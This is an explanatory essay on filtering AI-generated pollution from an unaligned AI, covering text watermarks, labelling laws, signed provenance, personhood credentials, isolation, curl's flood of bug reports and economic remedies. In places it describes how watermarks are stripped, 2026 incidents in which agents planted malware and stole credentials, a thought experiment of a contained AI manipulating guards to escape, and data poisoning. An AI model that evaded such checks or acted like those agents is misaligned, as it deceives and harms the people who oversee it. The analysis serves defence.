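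People might not notice when an AI reader begins to fail, because they rarely learn the correct answers. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, learning those answers helped participants resist a bad assistant. An institution could provide similar feedback by regularly testing its AI readers on questions whose answers it had established independently. It would need information it already trusted, and it would have to keep the test questions secret from anyone who wanted a reader to pass the test and fail elsewhere.

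## Filtering by source and cutting off contact

A boundary filter can also screen pages by their source alone. Such a filter does not have to recognise well-disguised text, but it needs reliable information about the source, which a dishonest publisher will try to hide. The mildest barrier of this kind is a mark that AI companies add to their own models' output, and the strictest is cutting off all contact with outsiders.

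### Watermarks

A language model often has several equally good words to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

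Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2024. In simplified form, it works as follows.

1. The program draws two candidate words using the model's usual probabilities. Both may be the same word.
2. It calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate from the key, the preceding words and the candidate itself. Without the key, the scores are as unpredictable as coin tosses.
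3. It writes the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie.
4. To check a text later, a detector recalculates the score of every word and counts the ones.

In unmarked text, about half the words score 1. When a marked model chooses between two equally likely words, its two candidates are the same word half the time, and that word has a 1/2 chance of scoring 1. The other half of the time the candidates differ, and the chance that at least one scores 1 is 3/4. Overall, 62.5% of words chosen this way therefore score 1. If only one word makes sense, as after "2 + 2 =", both candidates are that word and the text carries no mark at that point.

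With *n* such choices, a marked text has on average 0.25√*n* standard deviations more ones than chance would produce. Sixteen choices give an excess of one standard deviation, which is too small to prove anything. Four hundred choices give five standard deviations, which would occur by chance in about one human text in 3.5 million. The real method runs several rounds for each word and so needs less text, but short passages remain a problem. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, said watermarks harm quality only in texts below about 150 words. Most online comments are shorter than that, so watermarks are probably least useful against a swarm of commenting accounts.

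Editing also weakens the mark, which Anthropic expects to survive light changes but not a complete rewrite. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) says the pattern practically disappears if someone translates the text into English and back, or runs it through a freely available model on their own computer. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that human writing can also trigger the detector, even if Claude only proofread or translated it.

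The program that runs the model adds the watermark, so whoever controls that program can leave it out. An unaligned AI running its own copy of a downloadable model would use ordinary random numbers instead. An agent that disobeyed instructions while running on a company's servers would have less choice, because the company controls the program. Watermarks could therefore help investigators trace incidents like the one on GitHub. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model in that incident, among the models whose output now carries them. But the agent in the GitHub incident wrote short comments and code, which hold few marks, and it could have had another model reword its comments.

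Checking is also awkward. Anthropic so far offers its text detector only to organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and to companies with legal duties to check. Each company has its own key, so a checker would have to try many detectors. If each of 50 detectors wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000, together they would flag nearly 5% of human texts. Readers may also come to assume that unmarked text is human, which would usually be true but would mislead them when someone had deliberately removed or avoided the mark.

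### Labelling laws

European Union law now requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. This duty, set out in Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), and that grace period has now ended. The maximum fine for missing marks is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

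The duty to show readers a visible label is much narrower. According to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, it falls on deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and covers only deepfakes and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. That text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a named person takes responsibility for it. Ordinary marketing copy usually falls outside the rule, so most of the machine-written business sites that He and Govindan found would probably need no visible label.

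The marking duty also has gaps. GeekWeek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* lists exemptions for spelling correction, source code and communication solely between computer systems. Material generated before August 2026 needs no mark either. The exemption for communication between systems seems sensible for factory equipment, but it might also cover agents that leave each other messages.

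China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover more of the chain from generator to reader. They require visible labels for readers and hidden ones in a file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with it). Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI generation, it must tell readers that the content may be synthetic. This could catch some content from generators that ignore the law, depending on how well the platform's detector works.

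An AI system outside human control would not pay a fine. Uuk reports that the Commission considers AI agents covered by the Act's existing definitions, but the duties still fall on the people and companies behind them. If such a system has no operator, the law can apply only to the businesses the system depends on, such as hosting companies, platforms and the developer of its original model.

### Signed records and proof of personhood

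A watermark fails if the polluter doesn't cooperate. Signed provenance records avoid this weakness because only honest publishers have to take part. The most widely used standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash and a note on how the file was made. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. An unaligned AI cannot forge a newspaper's signature unless it steals the newspaper's key or finds a flaw in the system.

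Anthropic warns that taking a screenshot, converting a file or saving it again can remove such records. A reader who rejected every unsigned picture would therefore reject many genuine ones, including almost all of those from before the standard existed. They would also exclude evidence from witnesses who lacked suitable equipment or could not safely sign it.

A valid signature is evidence of where a file came from, but it doesn't show that the content is true. A camera can validly sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a fake. A newspaper that was deceived will sign the false story as it would any other. Key theft is also a realistic risk, since the Mythos 5 agent behind the PyPI attack stole credentials.

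Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a way to verify people rather than files. A trusted institution, such as a government, would check that an applicant is a real person and issue a credential. The holder could then prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing their name. If each person gets only one credential, and each credential opens only one account per website, nobody can easily run thousands of accounts on the same site.

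Credentials that limit how many accounts a swarm can run would help greatly against synthetic consensus. In the earlier example, 100 independent people and a swarm's 900 accounts together gave only as much information as about 1.2 independent people. If credentials limited the swarm to ten accounts, the figure would be about 60.

But people can lend or sell their credentials. A holder can also paste in text written by an AI, since the credential verifies the person and not the text. At $20 each, renting 900 accounts would cost $18,000, a small sum for a government or a large company. It would be harder to raise for the agents in the 2026 incidents, none of which obtained any money. Credentials make influence depend more on wealth, and in the 99-to-1 argument, humans hold most of the wealth. They also exclude people who lack the documents an issuer requires or have good reason to fear the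 issuer. An honest AI agent working for someone would need a separate way to get access.

### Approved sources and frozen archives

A stricter filter admits only sources on an approved list. It blocks unknown publishers however well they write, so an AI gains nothing by inventing thousands of names. Developers could choose training data this way, and a company could limit what its AI agents read.

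The list still admits any AI text that its approved sites carry. The web's best-connected domains carry less AI text than others, but Visokay and colleagues still estimated that it appears on more than a tenth of their pages. Approved sites also let outsiders contribute. The agents that published without permission in 2026 used GitHub and PyPI, which any list for programmers would include. A list could admit a site's own articles but leave out comments and uploads, but on GitHub this would exclude most of the content.

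A strict list also excludes much good material. Even on the least-connected domains, where AI text is most common, pages without it outnumber pages with it by more than two and a half to one. Many of the AI-free pages belong to local clubs, small businesses and individuals, who would have no easy way to show that they should be on the list.

Archives frozen before late 2022 contain almost no chatbot text, and nobody can add to them now if the keeper protects the copy. Publishing a hash of the whole archive lets others check that nothing has changed. An archive compiled today from old-looking web pages doesn't offer the same assurance, because a page can carry a false date. Even a frozen archive will still contain human falsehoods and anything people planted before the cut-off.

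Frozen archives also become less useful every year. Suppose 5% of the answers people need change each year. After four years, about 19% of the archive's answers would be wrong or missing, and after ten years about 40%. The loss would be small for geometry and severe for software, law or a new epidemic. Checked additions could be made to the archive, but the reliability of newer material would again depend on the people and programs doing the checking.

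### What contact a society needs

Christiano's tightly controlled settings for conversation are more restrictive than any list of sources. Considering what a society needs from outside helps show what would still be possible.

Trade requires prices, orders and contracts. Many of these fit into fixed forms, where a number or a product code leaves little room for persuasion. Machines and software are harder to admit safely, because the buyer has to run them. Scientists need each other's arguments, data and code. They can check a proof or rerun a program inside the fence, but checking a ten-year medical trial by repeating it would take another ten years.

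Detecting threats requires contact with the actors a society wants to avoid. If the society stopped watching the outside, it could not tell whether an unaligned AI was building weapons there. Some people therefore have to keep watching, and an AI would have good reason to deceive them first.

One compromise is to let the watchers see a lot but pass on very little. Suppose they may send one of eight agreed reports a day, such as "no change" or "new construction". Each report carries three bits of information, so a year of them carries 1,095 bits. That is enough for about 137 characters of ordinary text, roughly a ninth the length of the persuasive messages that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. An AI that completely controlled the watchers could not get an essay through, but it could still do serious harm with a single false report of an attack.

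Limits could also apply to conversations. In the same group's later experiments, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers held its messages to roughly human length and speed. Limiting the length and speed of outside messages might therefore remove much of an AI's advantage without ending contact. Nobody has tested this against a system free to choose its own aims and listeners.

### Reading a message from space

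Astronomers have considered a simpler case, in which a society receives a message from an unknown and possibly hostile intelligence. Hippke and Learned argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) that nobody could be certain of making a complex message of this kind safe.

They accept that people could print a simple picture and study it on paper, so any harm would come from its meaning. People would need a computer to study a large message. If the sender had compressed it, for example, the instructions for unpacking it would be a program, and running that program might be dangerous.

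Hippke and Learned then imagine the most careful test possible. A small group runs the message on a computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The message turns out to contain an AI, and the researchers have to talk to it to learn anything. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or approach a guard whose daughter is dying when he is on duty at night. Staff go home with their own feelings about the AI, a whistle-blower tells the public, and a movement forms to demand its release. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has some chance of escape in every period, it will eventually get out.

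The last step needs an extra assumption. If the chance of escape is 1% every year, the chance of an escape within a century is about 63%. But if it starts at 1% and halves each year as the guards improve, the chance that the AI ever escapes is only about 2%. The researchers could also end the test after a month. Hippke and Learned do show that containment can't be perfectly guaranteed, but the risk could still be small. They think it is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message.

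The comparison with polluted information fails in at least two ways. Humanity has never relied on messages from space, so it could destroy one without losing anything it already had, but people depend on information from strangers every day. Hippke and Learned also say that containment might work if only one group received the message, but not if amateurs could receive it too. Anyone can read a public website, so it is already too late to contain most online content this way.

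The problem on Earth is worse in another respect, because an AI trained on human writing would know a lot about human psychology, while a distant sender might know nothing about it. Hippke and Learned exempt plain text from the technical risk because interpreting it doesn't require an advanced computer. That was reasonable for human readers, but prompt injection means that plain text can work like code for an AI agent. A society that used AI systems to read its incoming messages would therefore lose some of the protection of reading them on paper.

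### Evidence from China's internet filter

China's national internet filter blocks many foreign news sites, but people can get round it with special software. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students in Beijing access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. The study had 1,800 participants, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*.

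Free access alone did not lead the students to seek politically sensitive information, but temporary encouragement did, with lasting effect. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for bypassing censorship, students earned $2.50 per quiz for answering questions that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After the four months of encouragement, these students spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had received only access. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep the service.

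Reading the foreign news changed what students knew and believed. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, they became more sceptical of their government and more pessimistic about the economy. But they passed only a little of what they had learned on to other people. In Chen and Yang's model, low demand and modest sharing could keep censorship effective even if many citizens had uncensored access.

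A filter with many gaps can therefore still shape what most people read, if they have little interest in bypassing it. China has also remained a major trading nation while filtering the internet, so selective barriers do not require economic isolation.

A filter against an unaligned AI would probably work less well than China's filter against foreign news. An AI might write for each reader, open accounts on platforms inside the filter, and change its approach when blocked, none of which the foreign newspapers did. The students also had to seek out the news, whereas a polluter would bring its content to them, and the result for encouragement suggests that a modest push can create lasting demand. The Chinese state can also punish people who break its rules and control the platforms inside the filter, while a society that wanted to keep its members free to read would have weaker tools. Much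 of what China's filter blocks is accurate reporting, so the experiment measures how well a barrier can keep information out, not whether people benefit from it.

### How outside content gets in indirectly

Outside content can reach people who never leave the fenced area. Travellers return with stories, and trading partners send reports and software. How much this matters depends on how often people repeat what they hear.

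Suppose each person who hears a story passes it on to *r* new people inside the fence, on average. If 100 people hear it outside and carry it in, and *r* is below 1, the total number who hear it is about 100/(1 − *r*). That is 111 people if *r* is 0.1 and 200 if *r* is 0.5. In either case, keeping out 99 of the 100 carriers would prevent about 99% of the spread. If *r* is above 1, the story can keep spreading until it runs out of new listeners, so a single carrier may be enough to start it. Chen and Yang's results suggest that *r* was low for the political news they studied, but it could be higher for a rumour designed to spread.

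Repetition also hides the source. If a trusted trading partner reads a planted report and repeats it in good faith, the report passes the filter because the partner's signature is genuine and its name is on the approved list. Only a record tracing the report to its original source would expose the problem, and people rarely keep such records of what they hear in conversation.

A laboratory that disconnects its computers from the internet can still bring in outside content through its models. If it installs a language model that a company trained on the open web, it also brings in any false claims or backdoors that model absorbed. The laboratory could train its own model on a frozen archive, but if it then improved that model with examples generated by a newer model, those examples could pass on hidden traits through subliminal learning. Besides disconnecting its computers, the laboratory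 would have to control where its models and training data come from.

Software can also give attackers a direct way in. In the PyPI attack, the attacker got in through a security company's routine check for malware. Other businesses that trusted that company could then have been exposed even if they had never used PyPI.

### How far the fence can reach

Whether a barrier works depends on how much has to get through before it does harm. Suppose a barrier stops 99% of harmful items, and the items differ enough that each has an independent 1% chance of getting through.

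| Separate attempts | Share admitted, on average | Chance that at least one gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | More than 99.9% |

The middle column matters most for bulk content. A developer who removes 99% of low-quality pages has solved most of the problem, because the damage depends roughly on what share of all pages are low-quality. Approved lists, limits on how much to take from each site and old archives can all help considerably. Carefully planted documents are an exception, since a few hundred may be enough to create a backdoor.

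Targeted persuasion falls between the columns. An AI trying to influence a particular official needs only a few conversations, but it has to reach that person and hold their attention. Personhood credentials and slow, short messages make this harder. Rules that stop any one person from changing what a powerful AI system does also help, because the persuader must then convince several people. If it has to convince three officials separately and has a 30% chance with each, its chance of convincing all three is 2.7%. The protection is much weaker if one official can persuade the others.

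The last column covers single dangerous messages, such as working instructions for a weapon or a text that makes an AI agent hand over control of a system. Strict isolation can reduce the number of attempts and give people time to notice a failure, but one message getting through may be enough to cause harm, and people and machines inside the fence can then copy it. The realistic aim is then to limit what any one reader can do with the message, for example by keeping an agent that reads outside pages away from passwords and weapons.

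No one has tested any of these barriers against an AI system that stayed outside human control. The evidence from China concerns people and a government, and Hippke and Learned's case is a thought experiment. The table's arithmetic applies to any sender, but an AI that learned from each failure could raise its chances above 1%, while defenders who studied the same failures could lower them.

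## What filtering costs and who pays

Every barrier that keeps out harmful material also keeps out some useful material. Whoever runs the barrier has to decide how suspicious something must be before they block it, and other people often bear the consequences.

### How much suspicion justifies blocking

Suppose an item is harmful with probability *p*. If someone admits it, it does harm *H* if it is harmful and brings value *V* if it is harmless. Blocking it brings nothing either way. Admitting it therefore gains (1 − *p*)*V* on average and loses *pH*, so blocking is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*. Rearranging gives the rule

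block when *p* > *V*/(*V* + *H*).

If a harmful page does nine times as much harm as a harmless page does good, a filter should block any page with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If it does 999 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Suppose one page in 500 is harmful and nobody can tell which. Every page then has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, so the 0.1% threshold blocks all of them, including 499 harmless pages for each harmful one.

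A filter helps by separating more likely cases from less likely ones. The table applies both thresholds to the earlier example of a filter with 99% sensitivity and specificity.

| Harmful pages | Chance that a flagged page is harmful | Chance that a passed page is harmful | If *H* = 9*V* | If *H* = 999*V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001% | Admit everything | Block flagged pages |
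| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.01% | Block flagged pages | Block flagged pages |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 0.11% | Block flagged pages | Block everything |

In the bottom row, someone who fears severe harm should reject even the pages that a very good filter has passed. A polluter could exploit this by making harmful pages so common that cautious readers cut themselves off from honest sources, even if those readers never accept a harmful page.

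Readers can also check an item before deciding. A perfect check saves *pH* for a reader who would otherwise have admitted the item, and (1 − *p*)*V* for one who would have blocked it. The check can never be worth more than *V*, because blocking the item unread loses at most *V*. So if checking a page takes more effort than the page is worth, a frightened reader will block it unread, however terrible the possible harm.

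The threshold for blocking a page also depends on whose losses the gatekeeper counts. Suppose a harmful page does readers nine times as much harm as a good page does them good. Readers are then best served if pages are blocked once the chance of harm exceeds 10%. A moderator who gets blamed for every harmful page, but feels only a tenth of the loss when a good one is blocked, will block at about 1.1%. A platform that gains the full value of each good page, but bears only a tenth of the harm from bad ones, won't block until about 53%.

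### The cost of checking

Spam costs other people far more than it earns its senders. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, a loss of about $100 for each dollar of revenue. The cost would have been much higher if firms had not invested in filters. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao calculated that car theft caused a third as much loss per dollar of revenue.

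The estimate is old, and it concerns people who wanted money, which an AI publishing to gain influence might not need.

A more recent case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that Apple and Microsoft include in their operating systems. From 2019, the project paid bounties to people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that after people began using chatbots to look for flaws, the project received about two reports a week. Three or four people examined each report, and each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it. Only about 5% of the reports described a real vulnerability.

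On those figures, each report took 1.5 to 12 hours. The team had to go through about 20 reports to find one real flaw, so each real flaw took 30 to 240 hours to find. When 15% of reports were real, as in earlier years, the same calculation gives 10 to 80 hours. Most of the seven people on the security team worked on curl part-time, and some might have had only three hours a week for it.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the programme had paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities over seven years. Stenberg hoped the best researchers would keep reporting without payment, though he had earlier acknowledged that some professionals would lose interest.

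By April the junk reports had stopped. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before chatbots. The end of the bounty may not be the only reason, since AI tools had also improved. Developers of many other projects told him that they too were receiving more and better reports, and it seems unlikely that all those projects had recently stopped paying for reports.

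The improvement did not reduce the work, because the number of reports had doubled. By May, more than one arrived every day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison quotes. If each report still took as long to handle as in 2025, the team would spend at least 10 hours a week on them, and perhaps more than 80. Too many reports can therefore exhaust a community even when most are honest and well written, much as junk reports can.

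A filter that rejected AI-written reports would have badly hurt curl by then, because almost every report used AI to some degree. In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws found in curl in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. She found it with a new scanning tool, which Stenberg presumes uses the company's AI models.

### The cost of delay

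In July 2026, curl tried the simplest filter and refused every vulnerability report. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the project would ignore reports from 1 July until 3 August. He later called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while (*What the bliss taught us*, 2026). The maintainers felt immediate relief and went back to improving the program. Paying customers continued to receive support throughout.

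Nobody yet knows whether attackers exploited a flaw that someone would have reported if not for the break. Stenberg thought it unlikely. The report of the serious flaw arrived six weeks after the break ended, so the team confirmed it within hours and released a fix 29 days after the report. If the researcher had found the flaw on 1 July, her report would have waited 33 days before anyone read it. Everyone who used curl bore the risk of such a delay, although the break benefited the maintainers.

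The break did not solve the problem for long. The October release fixed twenty-two vulnerabilities, compared with nine security fixes in the previous one. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them. Such flaws account for more than 90% of submissions from the last few years. Stenberg admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them before users receive a fix, but says the project sees no way to avoid this. Each report still takes as much work, but more people can share it.

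### Who gets shut out

The preprint server arXiv's restriction on survey articles, which Ma gave as a response to AI-assisted writing, also covers position papers, in which authors argue for a view. The server's computer science section now considers both types only after a journal or conference has accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* notes that moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion.

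The rule does not affect ordinary research papers. 404 Media corrected a report that had made it seem to cover all computer science papers still under review. The Decoder reports that authors have to supply proof of acceptance, so volunteer moderators can enforce the rule with little work and need not judge whether AI wrote anything.

But the rule treats a survey that a person wrote carefully the same as one a chatbot produced in an afternoon. Readers may wait months for the careful one while reviewers consider it, and some authors will never submit theirs to a journal. The rule also shifts the checking to reviewers at journals and conferences, who are dealing with their own flood of submissions.

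The effect on authors depends on where they work. The Stanford Digital Repository responded by inviting Stanford authors to publish their preprints there immediately. An independent researcher can post a survey on a personal website, but fewer readers will find it, and it will not carry a university's name.

In 2025, the English-language Wikipedia adopted a more targeted rule. Administrators can delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it contains plain signs that nobody checked a chatbot's output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that do not exist. Checking for these signs takes little time and should rarely lead to the deletion of a careful writer's article. However, a polluter can remove them just as easily, so the rule mainly catches careless people.

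Detectors with a low overall error rate can still shut out particular groups of people. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English examination. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words.

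Those detectors are now badly out of date, and the best commercial ones wrongly flag far fewer human texts. In Epoch AI's test, two detectors flagged no human passages, but the passages were by established writers, so the result is little guide to how detectors treat people still learning the language. An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, and all its mistakes fall on a group that wrote a tenth of those texts, that group faces a 10% false-alarm rate. Its members also have an obvious incentive to have a chatbot enrich their vocabulary, so the filter would encourage what it was meant to prevent.

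### Enclosure and the power of gatekeepers

Website owners often have good reasons to block AI crawlers or put their articles behind a paywall. Crawler traffic has strained Wikimedia's servers, for example, and publishers need to pay journalists. These restrictions may well benefit a single site, but the public web loses some of its best material.

Putting human-written pages behind walls can raise the polluted share of the open web without any new pollution. Suppose AI wrote 24 of every 100 open pages and people wrote the rest. If owners wall off half of the human pages and leave all the AI pages open, AI's share rises from 24% to 39%. Sites with careful writing have more to protect than sites that publish machine-written text in bulk, so the sites that leave are likely to be the ones most valuable to the commons. People who can't afford subscriptions then have to rely on what remains open.

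Blocking crawlers also works best against those that respect the block. A site usually lists what crawlers may access in a public file, which a crawler can ignore. An AI system outside human control would lack a company's legal reasons to comply. Paywalls and technical blocks are harder to get past, but a system that can open accounts can sometimes subscribe or steal a password.

Restricting access to web pages adds to the first-mover advantage that Shumailov and colleagues predicted, because newcomers can't collect pages that established companies copied when they were open. Large companies can also pay for licences. In the 99-to-1 argument, clean archives count as human wealth, but a few companies hold much of this material and may not want to share it.

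Filtering tends to concentrate power. Reiley and Rao found that economies of scale in stopping spam helped a few companies dominate email. A company that handles billions of messages sees new kinds of spam early and can spread the cost of its filter over many users, whereas somebody running a small mail server has to do the work alone. Users get a better filter, but they depend on the company's judgment. If its filter wrongly treats a charity's newsletter as spam, the charity loses most of its readers at once.

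Concentration also leaves an attacker with fewer filters to defeat. A polluter facing 1,000 independent filters would have to learn the weaknesses of each, but if one filter dominated, a polluter could reach nearly everyone by finding a gap in it or by persuading or deceiving the people in charge of it. Gatekeepers can also use any power to exclude information for their own interests, as China does when it blocks accurate foreign news.

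### An economic model of information pollution

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models a market with three kinds of participant. Producers choose between high-quality and low-quality content based on profit. A single platform decides how widely to promote each kind and how much to remove. Consumers see an unreliable sign of how good the content is and can pay to verify its quality.

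Zhang and Zhang assume in their model that AI can easily replace human labour in low-quality content, while high-quality content needs both. So when AI gets cheaper, the cost of poor content falls faster. For example, if AI makes up 80% of the cost of a poor article and 20% of the cost of a good one, halving the price of AI makes the poor article at least 40% cheaper and the good one about 10% cheaper. In their simulation, poor content took 57% of attention when AI was expensive and 95% when it was cheap.

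They identify three reasons why this market does not correct itself, and propose a remedy for each.

- **Producers ignore the harm they do to others.** A tax on low-quality content, equal to the damage it does, would make them pay for it.
- **The platform promotes content that holds attention, even when it harms people.** A legal duty to its users would require the platform to give their welfare some weight alongside its own profit.
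- **Consumers do too little checking.** One person's check makes the information more reliable for others, who don't pay for it. Provenance standards would help everyone to judge quality without so much checking of their own.

Zhang and Zhang prove that the three remedies together can produce the best possible outcome if technology does not change and the government has complete information. For a changing world, they propose an "information pollution index" and a tax that rises whenever the index is above its target.

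Their simulation only weakly supports this package. The combined policy achieved the highest welfare, but only 2.3% above the level with no policy. Pollution hardly changed, falling from 0.774 to 0.753 on a scale from zero to one, and trust fell from 0.312 to 0.272. A purely technical intervention reduced pollution much more, to 0.596. The simulated "tax" raised the platform's share of all revenue, so it fell on good content as well as bad. The simulation therefore did not test the tax the theory recommends. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they chose plausible parameters for the model rather than estimating them from real markets.

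A real tax would also need somebody to decide which content is low-quality, so it would have all the problems of filtering by content. Under the self-adjusting version, an AI that couldn't be taxed could publish enough poor content to push the index up, which would raise the tax on everybody else.

### Remedies that reach an actor nobody can tax or sue

The producers in the model respond to profit and obey the law. An unaligned AI with no operator might do neither, so the three remedies would affect it very differently.

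A tax on information pollution would miss an AI outside human control that has no address to bill. It could still reduce pollution from ordinary businesses, leaving checkers more time to deal with other sources. A government could instead tax hosting companies, which do have addresses and would pass the cost on to their customers. This would reach an AI that paid for its own hosting, but it would also make publishing more expensive for every honest website. An AI that used stolen or free computing power would still avoid the tax.

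A duty on platforms is more likely to work, because a platform can be sued no matter who wrote the content. A platform could fulfil the duty by promoting unknown accounts less until they had earned some trust. Signed provenance records don't depend on the polluter. But neither remedy does much about a page on an independent website, or about a true but misleading report from a publisher with a valid signature.

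### Making the sender pay

Another approach is to charge whoever submits something and return the money if it turns out to be good. Suppose a sender gains *R* if the receiver accepts an item and loses a deposit *D* if the receiver rejects it. A sender who expects acceptance with probability *q* will submit only if *qR* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*, which means

*q* > *D*/(*D* + *R*).

This has the same form as the rule for blocking, but now the sender judges the report. The average curl bounty was about $1,150. With a $50 deposit, submitting a report would have paid only for people who thought it had more than a 4% chance of being accepted. With a $200 deposit, the threshold would have been almost 15%, close to the share of reports that were real before the flood.

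Without a bounty, a deposit would discourage people much more. A volunteer whose only gain is satisfaction worth perhaps $20 to them would need to be 91% sure the team would accept the report before risking $200. Most people who report flaws to curl have never done so before, and they may not know how the team will judge their work. A deposit that a company's researcher would hardly notice could also be a week's income for someone in a poorer country.

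Stenberg considered a fee and a refundable deposit but rejected both. He argued that international payments, refunds and disputes would make more work for the project, and that charging would keep out some people with real findings. He also thought charging was a rather hostile step for a project that tries to be open to everyone, though he did not rule it out for the future.

The effect of a deposit on an AI outside human control would depend on whether the AI had money and how much it needed to publish. The agents in the 2026 incidents had no money, so even a small deposit might have stopped them. An AI with an income could treat lost deposits as an ordinary expense. At $1 each, a million junk pages would cost $1 million, but the 250 documents that gave Souly's models a backdoor would cost only $250. Charges therefore discourage bulk publishing much more than the publishing of a few carefully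 chosen items. They also require a point of entry where someone can collect them, and the open web has none.

Requiring proof of identity makes it harder for people to come back after a ban. On the site where curl receives its reports, a banned user could open another account the following week. Personhood credentials would make that more difficult, but many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms, and its maintainers don't care who they are as long as the flaw is real.

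Projects can also ask senders for work instead of money. Stenberg asks anyone who reports a flaw to include a script that reproduces it and, if possible, a fix. Without the script, the maintainers have to write one themselves. Curl runs about 200 automatic checks on proposed code changes, so that nobody spends time on a change until it passes. In January 2026, Stenberg said that junk code changes had not been a problem for curl, even while junk vulnerability reports were overwhelming it.

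This requirement does not depend on the sender's wealth, identity or use of AI, and it moves much of the work of checking back to the sender. An unaligned AI that met it honestly would have contributed something useful. But a test finds only the problems its writers thought to look for, and the agent on GitHub presented its malware as a fix for a crash, so working code could still have hidden an attack. Most public information also has no equivalent test. A journalist can publish the documents behind a story, but readers can't run a script to check whether the documents are genuine.
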